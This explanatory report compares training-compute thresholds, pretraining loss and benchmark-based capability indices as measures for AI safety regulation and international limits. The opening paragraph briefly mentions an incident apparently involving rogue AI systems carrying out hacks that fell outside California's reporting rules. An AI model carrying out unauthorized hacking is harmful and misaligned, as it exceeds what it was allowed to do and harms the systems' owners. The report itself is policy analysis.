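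He also blamed reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold for leaving the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, but that may be only part of the explanation. California said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*), which depends largely on the type and severity of the harm. Lowering the compute threshold would bring more models under the law but would not necessarily make an incident like this one reportable.

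The disclosure also matters for proposed international agreements. backslashN discusses Plan A, a proposal for developers to share algorithmic advances publicly. The rationale was that sharing would be safe as long as inspectors monitored every computing cluster large enough to exploit the advances. If frontier models need less compute than the plan assumed, smaller clusters become dangerous sooner, and another commenter concluded that a pause under the plan could not last as long. Nesov was less pessimistic because the most dangerous capabilities may still need large training runs. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, as he supposes, a rival would still need 10²⁶ to match it after a threefold gain in efficiency.

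### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that a threshold only selects models for closer assessment, which can use slower and more expensive tests, and was never meant to settle whether a model is dangerous. Toh and Jain (2026) take this view in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. They rank three measures from lowest to highest in both cost and accuracy: training compute, benchmarks, and tests for specific dangerous capabilities. Because the relationship between compute and capability changes over time, they conclude that compute "should set a floor, not a ceiling".

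The laws fit this description fairly well. In the EU, a developer over the threshold can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing such risk. The Commission can also change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. SB 53 does not ban models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Singer and colleagues, its purpose is to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy by having companies disclose their practices and giving government bodies the power to verify them.

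Using compute as a filter is a good answer to the complaint that it is imprecise, but the answer is weaker for dangerous models the filter misses than for harmless ones it selects. The developer of a harmless model does some unnecessary paperwork, while a dangerous model that is missed may never get a closer look. Kaplan's figures suggest that a threshold of 10²⁶ could realistically miss a dangerous model, so they count against that threshold even as a filter.

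A lower threshold would help, but it would also cover more developers whose models pose little risk. Applying it only to large companies, as Anthropic proposes, would cover fewer of these developers but could miss a small company with an unusually efficient method. Regulators could also apply a law to all of a company's advanced models once any one of them crosses the threshold, so that those trained with less compute are also scrutinized. With any of these changes, compute would still give regulators an early and inexpensive indication of where to look.

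Compute is much less suitable as a shared limit on how capable models may become. If every developer agreed to stay under 10²⁶ operations, the one with the best algorithms could build the most capable model, and all of them would have a reason to work harder on algorithms. A limit on the model's performance would avoid this problem. This is partly why a METR staff member, speaking personally in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considered perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for pacing development.

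## Pretraining loss as a common measure

Pretraining loss is a base model's average error when it predicts text outside its training data. Unlike training compute, loss measures one result of training, so a developer that finds a better algorithm can lower it without using more operations. Developers can measure loss as soon as pretraining ends, without a harness, elicitation or test questions. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that all leading developers adopt loss as a shared measure. Anthropic responded in December with its own loss curve and an argument that a limit based on loss alone would not work.

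### How to calculate loss

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To measure loss, a researcher takes a held-out text, which is one that the developer kept out of training, and looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually followed. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. The researcher shows the model "I really like" and looks up the probability of "chocolate", then does the same for the other tokens. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

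L = −(1/N) Σ log p(token given the preceding text)

N is the number of tokens the model predicts. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. Suppose the model gives "really" a probability of 10%, "like" 50% and "chocolate" 2%. The negative logarithms are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.91, so the loss is their average, 2.30 nats per token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero.

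Perplexity expresses the same result in a different form:

perplexity = exp(L)

In the example the perplexity is 10, which means the model did as well as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens each time. Researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity" or "cross-entropy loss". These figures measure only prediction and, as Raschka notes, log-perplexity does not measure how often a model succeeds at tasks.

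Loss per token also depends on how a model splits text. Each developer uses a tokenizer, a program that divides text into tokens, and one tokenizer might keep "chocolate" whole while another cuts it in two. Suppose two models each predict the same 1,000-byte text at a total cost of 200 nats. They are equally good at predicting it, because both gave the text as a whole the same probability. But if the first model's tokenizer splits the text into 250 tokens and the second's splits it into 200, their losses differ:

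- First model: 200 / 250 = 0.80 nats per token
- Second model: 200 / 200 = 1.00 nats per token

Dividing by the length of the text in bytes removes the difference. One bit is about 0.693 nats (the natural logarithm of 2), so for both models

bits per byte = 200 / (1,000 × 0.693) = 0.289

This figure also shows how far the model could compress the text. A standard coding method uses fewer bits for tokens to which the model assigns higher probability, and it would store these 1,000 bytes in about 289 bits, or 36 bytes, plus the model itself. Researchers therefore often describe a good predictor as a good compressor.

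### OpenAI's figures

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed this in a post called *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5 on a held-out sample of the company's own code, and linked several log-perplexity levels to abilities that appeared in the models.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Model | Ability that Pachocki links to this level |
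|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 | Productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Recent models | "Transformative capabilities" in fields such as cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | Unnamed | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
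| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Future models | Further transformative capabilities, which he cannot specify |

A model at the bottom of the table would predict each token of OpenAI's code about as well as if it had narrowed the choice to two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki argues for using loss on the grounds that pretraining creates a model with many latent abilities, which developers then bring out with prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. His main example is GPT-4, whose base model could already make good use of step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's later work to elicit that ability led to its reasoning models. If he is right, a base model's loss indicates what developers may eventually get out of it, including abilities for which no test exists yet. Loss also remains useful for longer than most benchmarks. Pachocki points out that running GPT-2 on most modern benchmarks would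 make little sense, and that models had largely saturated the benchmarks of GPT-2's time by the time of GPT-4.

The evidence that particular levels of loss produce particular abilities is weaker. Pachocki says nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which level. The mathematical results followed an upgrade to a model at about 0.76, but he does not describe a test in which only the pretraining changed. thezvi accepts the account of the results but questions the causal link, because many things about AI systems were improving at the same time. The range of 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation from recent progress, and Pachocki gives no calculation that ties it to a specific danger. He still wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

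He concedes four weaknesses in the measure:

- Developers use different test data and train on different mixtures of data, so their figures are hard to compare.
- Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task that people care about.
- It misses advances outside pretraining, most notably chain-of-thought reasoning.
- Nobody knows the lowest loss that a model could achieve on a given text.

### Comparing two developers

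Microsoft has provided the only direct comparison so far of pretraining loss between two companies' models. According to thezvi, Microsoft's AI head, Mustafa Suleyman, announced that MAI-2 Base had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test data, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. OpenAI had given Microsoft permission to use the data, and the two companies use the same tokenizer, so the numbers are in the same unit. Suleyman called the access to OpenAI's data a special case and suggested that developers might need to report bits per byte and use other test sets in future.

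A common tokenizer matters a great deal because the differences in loss between models can be small. In the example of the 1,000-byte text, the choice of tokenizer alone changed the loss by 0.20, almost as much as the improvement of about 0.23 between GPT-3.5 and the OpenAI model that produced the mathematical results.

Bits per byte would not make the comparison entirely fair, because the result also depends on how closely the training data resembles the test. If two developers had equally good algorithms and equal compute, but one trained mostly on code and the other mostly on books and scientific papers, the first would probably have the lower loss on OpenAI's code and the second on a biology textbook. Neither result would show which model was more capable overall, and the loss on code could make the second model seem to know less about viruses than it does.

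Pachocki says that predicting code is a poor proxy for the general capabilities of OpenAI's earlier models GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they were trained on, and he suggests using general text instead to compare them with modern models. He reported the figures for code because OpenAI relies on them most to judge its current progress.

Training data may also account for most of the progress that developers want to measure. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from each of those years, and trained small models on the combinations. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better models and training methods. Because the training data varied, they compared their models on ten benchmarks rather than by loss on a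 fixed text. Their runs used at most 10¹⁹ operations, a millionth of the European legal threshold, so the proportions may be different at the frontier. But if data matters nearly as much there, loss becomes difficult to compare even between successive models from a single company.

Developers could reduce this problem by measuring loss on several kinds of text and reporting each result separately. A model with an unusual training mixture would then have uneven scores, which would be more informative than a single high or low figure. Every participant would also have to keep the test texts out of its training data. OpenAI's private code meets this requirement more easily than anything on the public internet, but outsiders can't check the results without OpenAI's cooperation.

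### The acceleration in 2026

METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a line with two straight segments to the pretraining losses of 13 OpenAI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out an internal OpenAI model that also appears on the paper's chart.

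The difference in slopes matters a lot to anyone who wants to set a limit. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70, the upper end of the range Pachocki expects to matter, would take about five months at the faster rate and about 2.7 years at the slower one.

The slower rate is an average over a very uneven period. A decline of 0.022 a year adds up to about 0.07 between late 2022 and early 2026, but the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was about 0.08. Progress then almost stopped. As thezvi points out, GPT-5.2's base model scored only slightly better than GPT-4's nearly three years earlier, although the larger GPT-4.5 did better. The factor of seven therefore compares 2026 with a period that contained one rapid improvement followed by a long plateau. It does not show a break in decades of steady progress, and less than a year of data is too little to make it a reliable forecast.

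In a footnote, Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, though he adds that AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models. gw (2026), a critic on the forum LessWrong, offers a similar explanation in *gw's Shortform* and faults the METR analysis for leaving it out. In gw's account, OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved its problems and applied the research accumulated over that time in a single model, known as Spud, which appeared around March 2026. By then OpenAI had far more computing power than its earlier models had used, so it could follow Spud with several larger training runs in quick succession. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, and that the largest training runs take three or four months, so the timing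 is plausible.

gw presents this as the explanation that others have to beat, without claiming that it is definitely true. It fits the plateau well, and it implies that the rapid decline could end once OpenAI has caught up. If AI systems were doing most of the research, each improvement could speed up the next, and the decline might continue or become faster still. Pachocki thinks something like this is possible as soon as 2027, when AI could produce an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining. Nobody can tell from a loss curve alone which of these processes is at work, because both would produce the same steep line at first.

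The acceleration could also be partly an artefact of measurement. thezvi reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about AI scaling, has this concern about the shape of the graph. thezvi doubts it, but notes that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data.

A small test makes each figure less certain. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 2 nats (an invented figure) and the test has 100,000 independent tokens, the standard error of the average is about 0.006, three times a gap of 0.002 between two models. Comparisons between models are more precise than this suggests, because all the models are tested on the same text and have high loss on mostly the same passages. Random error would also have to favour one model after another in 2026 to produce such a long decline. A gradual change in the training data seems a more plausible cause. If OpenAI had begun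 to train on much more code resembling its own, loss on this test would have fallen faster than loss on other text.

The figures also may not account for OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. For example, if the new tokenizer splits the test code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4's loss would have been about 0.96 per new token instead of 0.91, and the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o would have been about 0.05 instead of less than 0.01. Correcting for this would make progress before 2026 look faster, so the acceleration would look smaller. It would not explain the steep decline after February 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

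Cotra and colleagues discuss what more data would help interpret the figures. Losses on ordinary prose and mathematics, in bits per byte, would show whether the models improved as quickly on text unlike OpenAI's code. Raschka would like the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods.

### Why equal drops in loss are not equal gains in capability

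Even a perfect model could not reach a loss of zero on real text, because some tokens cannot be predicted with certainty. For example, if a programmer could sensibly have called a variable either "total" or "sum", even a perfect model could not reliably predict which name the programmer picked. If one token in ten were an even choice between two options like this, those tokens alone would add 0.069 to any model's loss. This unavoidable loss is the floor, and Pachocki says nobody knows its value.

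Researchers usually describe how loss falls with compute by a formula of this form:

L = E + A / C^α

E is the floor, C is training compute, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from smaller training runs. A developer can reduce only the part of the loss above E. The table shows how much more compute the same method would need to get from a loss of 0.80 to 0.70 for different floors, using an illustrative value of 0.15 for α.

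| Floor | Reducible loss at 0.80 | Reducible loss at 0.70 | Increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | About 7 times |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | About 100 times |
| 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.05 | About 1,500 times |

A drop of 0.10 in loss could thus be a modest step or an enormous one. Better algorithms would reduce the compute required but would not show where the floor is. An agreement that allowed loss to fall by 0.05 a year would have the same problem, since the practical meaning of that limit would change as models approached a floor that none of the parties could locate.

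Pachocki expects that as loss approaches its floor, smaller reductions will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. A plausible reason is that most tokens are easy to predict and models learn them early, so the remaining errors are concentrated in passages that require more difficult skills, such as working out how a change in one file affects another. Suppose only one token in 1,000 depends on such a skill, and learning it raises the probability a model assigns to the correct token from 10% to 90%. The average loss falls by only about 0.002, even though the new skill might be what a hacker needs.

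Loss has a true zero as a measure of prediction error, but this does not make it a ratio scale for capability, or even mean that equal drops in loss reflect equal gains in capability. Loss can at most rank base models, and only on text that is a fair test of all the models being compared.

### Loss compared with a capability index

For safety assessment, the ranking of finished systems usually matters more than that of base models. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, which developers can use to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to basing a limit on it, partly because loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, and supports this objection with data from both companies.

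Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve next to OpenAI's, and loss falls over time in both. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's curve begins with Claude 1 and that its lowest point is the company's most capable internally deployed system, which the company has not released. The companies used different data and units, so a lower point on one curve does not mean its developer has the better model. Readers can compare only the shapes of the curves, not their slopes, which are also in different units.

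Kaplan then compared loss with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. IT之家 and Faisal report the same figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

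The first three models have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. OpenAI achieved most of this gain by training its models with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.6 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

Anthropic's scores differ from the public ones. Epoch AI gives o3 a score of 147.06, about 2 points lower than Anthropic's, but this difference is small compared with the 22-point gap. The public index also kept rising during OpenAI's plateau in pretraining, from 147.06 for o3 in April 2025 to 155.07 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December.

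Suppose developers had agreed in 2024 not to build a model with a loss below 0.89 on OpenAI's test. The agreement would have ruled out GPT-4.5, which had a loss of 0.876, but allowed o3, which had a loss of 0.902. Any limit between those two values would have had the same effect. GPT-4.5 would therefore have been the first model stopped, although it scored 12 points lower than o3 on the index.

A stricter limit would not have solved the problem. To stop o3 but allow GPT-4o and o1, developers would have had to set the limit between 0.902 and 0.904 and measure loss accurately enough to enforce it. By contrast, a limit of 145 on Anthropic's index would have stopped o3 and allowed the other three.

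Defenders of loss can reply that the comparison mixes models with and without reasoning training. OpenAI gave this training to o1 and o3, but not to GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. Of the two models without it, the one with the lower loss scores 10 points higher. Loss may therefore be a reasonable guide when developers use similar post-training, although one pair of models is very little evidence. Pachocki could also say that a base model with a loss of about 0.90 already had the latent ability to reach o3's level, and that OpenAI had not elicited it in GPT-4o.

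That reply supports the claim that pretraining matters, but it raises a problem for a limit based on loss. When OpenAI released GPT-4o, nobody could have predicted from its loss of 0.904 that later training would take a model with the same loss to 149. An assessor who wants to know whether a base model is safe to develop further needs an estimate of what the best post-training could add, and the loss does not provide one. Kaplan, as quoted by Faisal, makes this point by describing loss as "a lower bound on model capabilities". A low loss is good evidence that a model can do a lot, but a safety limit is meant to keep systems below a given level, so it requires good evidence that a model can't do more than that, which a high loss does not provide.

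Within a company, loss can serve as an early warning because it is available before post-training begins. An unexpectedly large drop can give the developer time to strengthen its security and prepare more demanding tests, but an unchanged loss does not justify less testing. If OpenAI had reused GPT-4o's safety assessment for o3 because their losses differed by only 0.002, it would have skipped testing a model that was far better at reasoning.

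## Indices that combine many benchmarks

A capability index estimates one score for each finished system from its results on many benchmarks. Researchers build such indices because any single benchmark is informative for only some models, and usually only for a short time. Kaplan compared pretraining loss with an index of this kind.

A benchmark separates models only if its tasks are neither far too hard nor far too easy for them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each problem. OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of everyday reasoning. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

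Evaluators can replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one, but then older and newer models have scores on different benchmarks. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the 6,802 possible scores. Many pairs of models therefore have few or no benchmarks in common.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Examiners face the same problem when students sit different exams. Their solution is item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. The ECI applies the method to AI models, using the earlier formula for the chance of success with whole benchmarks in place of single tasks:

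score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_b(C_m − D_b)))

- C_m is the capability of model m. This is the number that Epoch publishes as the model's ECI.
- D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, which is the capability at which a model should score 50%.
- a_b is the benchmark's slope, which is steep if its tasks are all about equally hard and shallow if their difficulty varies widely.

Ho and colleagues estimated each benchmark's difficulty from the scores instead of setting it in advance. They started every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted them all to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty to discourage extreme values. The calculation takes a few seconds. It uses no information about release dates, training compute or developers, so the steady rise in capability over time is a finding rather than an assumption of the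 method.

The definitions of model capability and benchmark difficulty are circular. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that models count as more capable if they do well on difficult benchmarks, and benchmarks count as more difficult if capable models do badly on them. Both can be estimated at once when models have taken several of the same benchmarks.

### An example with three models

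Suppose three models have these scores on two benchmarks (all the numbers in this example are invented):

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | Not tested |
| Y | 88% | 27% |
| Z | Not tested | 73% |

X and Z have no test in common, but Y took both benchmarks, so its scores link them. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1 and the easy one has a difficulty of 0, X's score of 50% gives it a capability of 0. Y's 88% on the easy benchmark gives it a capability of 2. Its 27% on the hard benchmark puts it 1 unit below that benchmark's difficulty, which is therefore 3. Z's 73% on the hard benchmark puts its capability 1 unit above that, at 4. The formula also predicts scores of 98% for Z on the easy benchmark and 5% for X on the hard one, which evaluators could check.

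The result depends on the assumed slopes. If the hard benchmark had a slope of 0.5, Y's capability would be 2 units below the benchmark's difficulty instead of 1, so the difficulty would be 4 and Z's capability would be 6. Both sets of values match all four scores.

Testing another model on both benchmarks could show which slope is correct. Suppose model W scored 95% on the easy benchmark, which gives it a capability of 3. It should score 50% on the hard benchmark if the slope is 1, and 38% if the slope is 0.5. Real scores contain random error, so a reliable fit needs many models tested on both benchmarks.

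### What "10 points more" means

Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty in the example would leave every predicted score the same, because the formula uses only the gaps between them. Multiplying all the capabilities and difficulties by 10 and dividing the slopes by 10 would also leave the predicted scores the same. The scores therefore can't determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit.

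An index's developers have to choose its zero point and unit. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale. A 10-point lead is therefore half the estimated gap between those two models.

A 10-point difference on the index changes a test's score by an amount that depends on the test's slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, which tests machine learning on unusual problems, with ARC-AGI, which consists of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

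| Benchmark | Slope | Expected score at ECI 140 | Expected score at ECI 150 | Points needed to go from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 0.08 | 39% | 59% | About 35 |
| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | 25% | 72% | About 13 |

A 10-point increase in a model's index score multiplies its odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 2.2 on WeirdML and 8 on ARC-AGI.

According to Epoch, a 10-point rise should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, which would make the ECI an interval scale. But the essay *General capability* points out that the equal intervals come from the formula, and compares the ECI to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 may not be the same increase in intelligence as one from 115 to 130.

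A check by Ho and colleagues supports the criticism. They replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line that goes flat at 0% and 100%, and it predicted scores about as well. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 75% to 95% is a larger gain in capability under the S-curve (1.85 units) than a rise from 50% to 75% (1.10 units). Under the straight line, it is a smaller gain. If the data can't show which curve is right, they can't show which gain was larger. Overlapping benchmarks reduce the problem, because a model near the top of one test may be in the middle of another.

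Comparisons between models that are far apart deserve particular caution. The paper estimates that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 by about 1 unit and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 by about 0.6, although many people were more impressed by the jump to GPT-4. The jump to GPT-5 may have felt smaller because several notable models came out in between. The estimate for GPT-3 is also based on little data.

Even if the index's intervals are equal, other quantities do not necessarily rise in proportion to the score. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. At that rate, a gain of 10 points would mean tasks about four times as long.

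### How well the index predicts other results

Ho and colleagues validated their capability scores against METR's time horizons. They fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of time horizon on a random 60% or so of the models METR had tested, then checked it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85). Only 18 of the 38 individual benchmarks had enough data for the same check, and their median R² was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about 10 models.

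This is good evidence that the index measures more than success on its own benchmarks, because METR's tasks were not among them. It is weaker evidence of general capability, because METR's tasks mostly involve software and any two measures that rise steadily over time will be strongly correlated.

The researchers also checked whether their results depended on a few benchmarks by repeatedly removing random groups of benchmarks and refitting the remaining data. In the full data, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year. Across 100 refits, the median was 0.54, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart in the paper and 20 points apart on the public scale, so 0.55 units is roughly 13 points. Epoch AI now estimates that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with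 6 for models without reasoning.

Ho and colleagues also used a long series of scores to make a new estimate of algorithmic progress, and found that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations to reach would take 10²⁵ after about 15 months, rather than the 27 months implied by the 2024 estimate. However, the calculation depends on how much extra compute improves a model, which the researchers could estimate from only three families of Meta's Llama models. The results for individual families are consistent with anything from no improvement to a fiftyfold reduction a year.

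### Detecting an acceleration

If AI systems took over much of AI research, capabilities might start to improve much faster. Several benchmarks saturating in quick succession would be weak evidence of this, since they could just be about equally hard. An index corrects for difficulty, so a steeper rise in its score over time would be better evidence.

Ho and colleagues tested this idea on simulated data. They created models whose capabilities suddenly began to improve two, four or eight times as fast, gave each model scores on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks, and added noise. They then estimated capabilities from the scores alone and fitted a line with two straight segments to the estimates for the best models. If the later segment was steep enough compared with the earlier one, they counted this as an acceleration.

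With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. Detection time depended more on noise than on the size of the acceleration. Raising noise from half to four times its baseline level made detection take about four times as long.

The method also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the conditions. Suppose there is a 10% chance that progress really does double in some period, and that the method never misses a real case. The probability that a reported acceleration is real would then be

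0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.38) = 23%

An alarm would be a reason to investigate further, as the researchers recommend, but far too weak a reason for an automatic pause.

On real data, the method found that the rate of progress rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year around April 2024. This 1.95-fold increase fell just short of the researchers' threshold of 2. The change resembles the acceleration METR found in time horizons in 2024, when the doubling time fell from about seven months to four.

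The delay of two to three months also depends on evaluators testing new models promptly. An acceleration inside a company would not affect the public index until the company released its new models or let evaluators publish results for them.

### The current method and its uncertainty

Epoch and researchers at Google DeepMind collaborated on the paper, which Google DeepMind funded. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the ECI as an independent product based on 41 benchmarks.

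Epoch has since replaced the single best fit with a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope. The published ECI is the average of the plausible values for a model's capability. It comes with a 90% credible interval, which has a 90% probability of containing the true value, according to the method. Each benchmark has its own noise level, which is greatest for scores around 50%.

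A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI, because scores near either extreme give little information about its position. The uncertainty still varies widely, as these figures from Epoch's September 2026 data show.

| Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
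| GPT-5.1 | 149.6 | 148.6 to 150.8 |
| Qwen3-Max | 143.8 | 140.5 to 157.8 |
| StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B | 54.3 | 32.6 to 71.8 |

If developers had agreed on a limit of 160, the top three models would all have exceeded it on average score, but all three intervals extend below it. The developers would have to decide in advance how confident they needed to be that a model was over the limit. For example, they could treat a model as over it once the top of its interval crossed 160, much as OpenAI has treated some models as High when it could not rule out that they had reached that level.

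The order of the three models could be more certain than their overlapping intervals suggest, because their estimates can share errors. For example, if Epoch has overestimated the difficulty of a benchmark used to test all three, it may have overestimated all their capabilities.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no intervals, because Epoch fixes their values by definition. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to these two. The intervals do not account for the possibility that the formula or the choice of benchmarks is wrong.

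A model's ECI can change even if nobody tests it again, because new results for other models alter the estimated difficulty of the benchmarks. Epoch may also revise the two fixed points. An agreement based on the ECI would have to specify a version of the data and method, or a model that was under the limit could later exceed it without having changed.

### Anthropic's internal version

Anthropic adapted Epoch's published code to build its own index, and Kaplan's comparison with pretraining loss used that index. According to the online reference entry *Epoch AI*, the data cover about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic. The private tests let the company include unreleased models and skills that public benchmarks cover poorly. But outsiders can't check those tests, and few results link them to the public ones, so the scores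 are not directly comparable with Epoch's. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) renamed its index to distinguish it from Epoch's.

Anthropic tracks the slope of this index in evaluations under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's safety framework. One risk the framework covers is that AI systems could automate AI research. Testing this directly would mean covering many kinds of research work, whereas the slope reflects their combined result. If automation is making research much faster, Anthropic's best models should improve faster than before.

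A comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay about Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic's figures. The company's best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 improved by about 13.6 points a year, based on eight models. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that trend, or roughly five months ahead of it. The essay asks whether this was a temporary jump or the start of faster progress.

One model isn't enough to answer that question, because the result depends heavily on the period used to calculate the new slope. If Anthropic's previous models were exactly on the old line, progress would be 3.6 times as fast as the old trend when measured from two months before Mythos Preview, but only 1.9 times as fast when measured from six months before.

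Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was only about 1 point above the old trend line. The commenter took this as a sign that Mythos had not accelerated research enough to affect Opus. That is possible, but there had been little time for any effect to show. Opus 4.7 was also less capable than Mythos Preview, so it did not change the slope at the frontier. Even a steeper slope would not prove automation, since a much larger training run could also cause a jump.

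Anthropic also compares new models with its capability frontier. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes from the scaling policy evaluations that, overall, the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. An index can help check such a claim, but the new model might still be stronger in one dangerous area, as in the earlier virology example.

### The Artificial Analysis index

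Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, publishes a simpler index. Version 5.0.1 combines nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge), according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company chooses the weights, and each category counts for a quarter of the total. A reader can trace a score back to its components with simple arithmetic, which is much harder with the ECI.

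The disadvantage is that changing the tests changes the scale. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reported that when Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.0, the leading models scored 50 or below on its harder tests. In June 2026, the company upgraded three evaluations, removed one and changed the weights (Artificial Analysis, 2026). An August update to the models that grade the answers raised scores slightly, and Artificial Analysis listed Claude Opus 5 first with 63. In version 4.3, it upgraded one test of computer tasks and replaced a banking test with one on automating business work.

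Artificial Analysis now gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 57 at its highest effort setting and 43 at its lowest. Opus 5 scored higher in August, but on different tests, so the scores don't show which model is stronger. A rule based on this index would therefore have to specify both the index version and the effort setting.

Epoch can add a harder benchmark to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and estimate the benchmark's difficulty from models that were also tested on older ones, so the scale shifts only slightly. A fixed set of benchmarks run on every model would be harder to update, but it would be easier to audit and require fewer statistical assumptions.

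### Weaknesses of the ECI

The choice of benchmarks affects what an index measures. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably favour areas such as mathematics and reasoning, and that benchmarks in general cover only part of the work people would pay for. The weighting can also be arbitrary. Standard item response theory uses the result of each question, but the ECI uses each benchmark's average score because results for individual questions are often unavailable. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would therefore roughly double its influence on the index.

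Epoch AI says in its *FAQ* that it looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. The results also stay stable when random benchmarks are removed, which shows that no small group of tests drives the trend, but this check can't reveal the effect of skills that none of the tests cover.

Sparse data are a particular problem at the frontier, where safety decisions matter most. The newest and hardest benchmarks have few high scores, so nearly all their results are on the flat lower part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated these benchmarks' difficulty as a result. Epoch's requirement of four informative scores excludes the worst cases, and the credible intervals show some of the remaining uncertainty.

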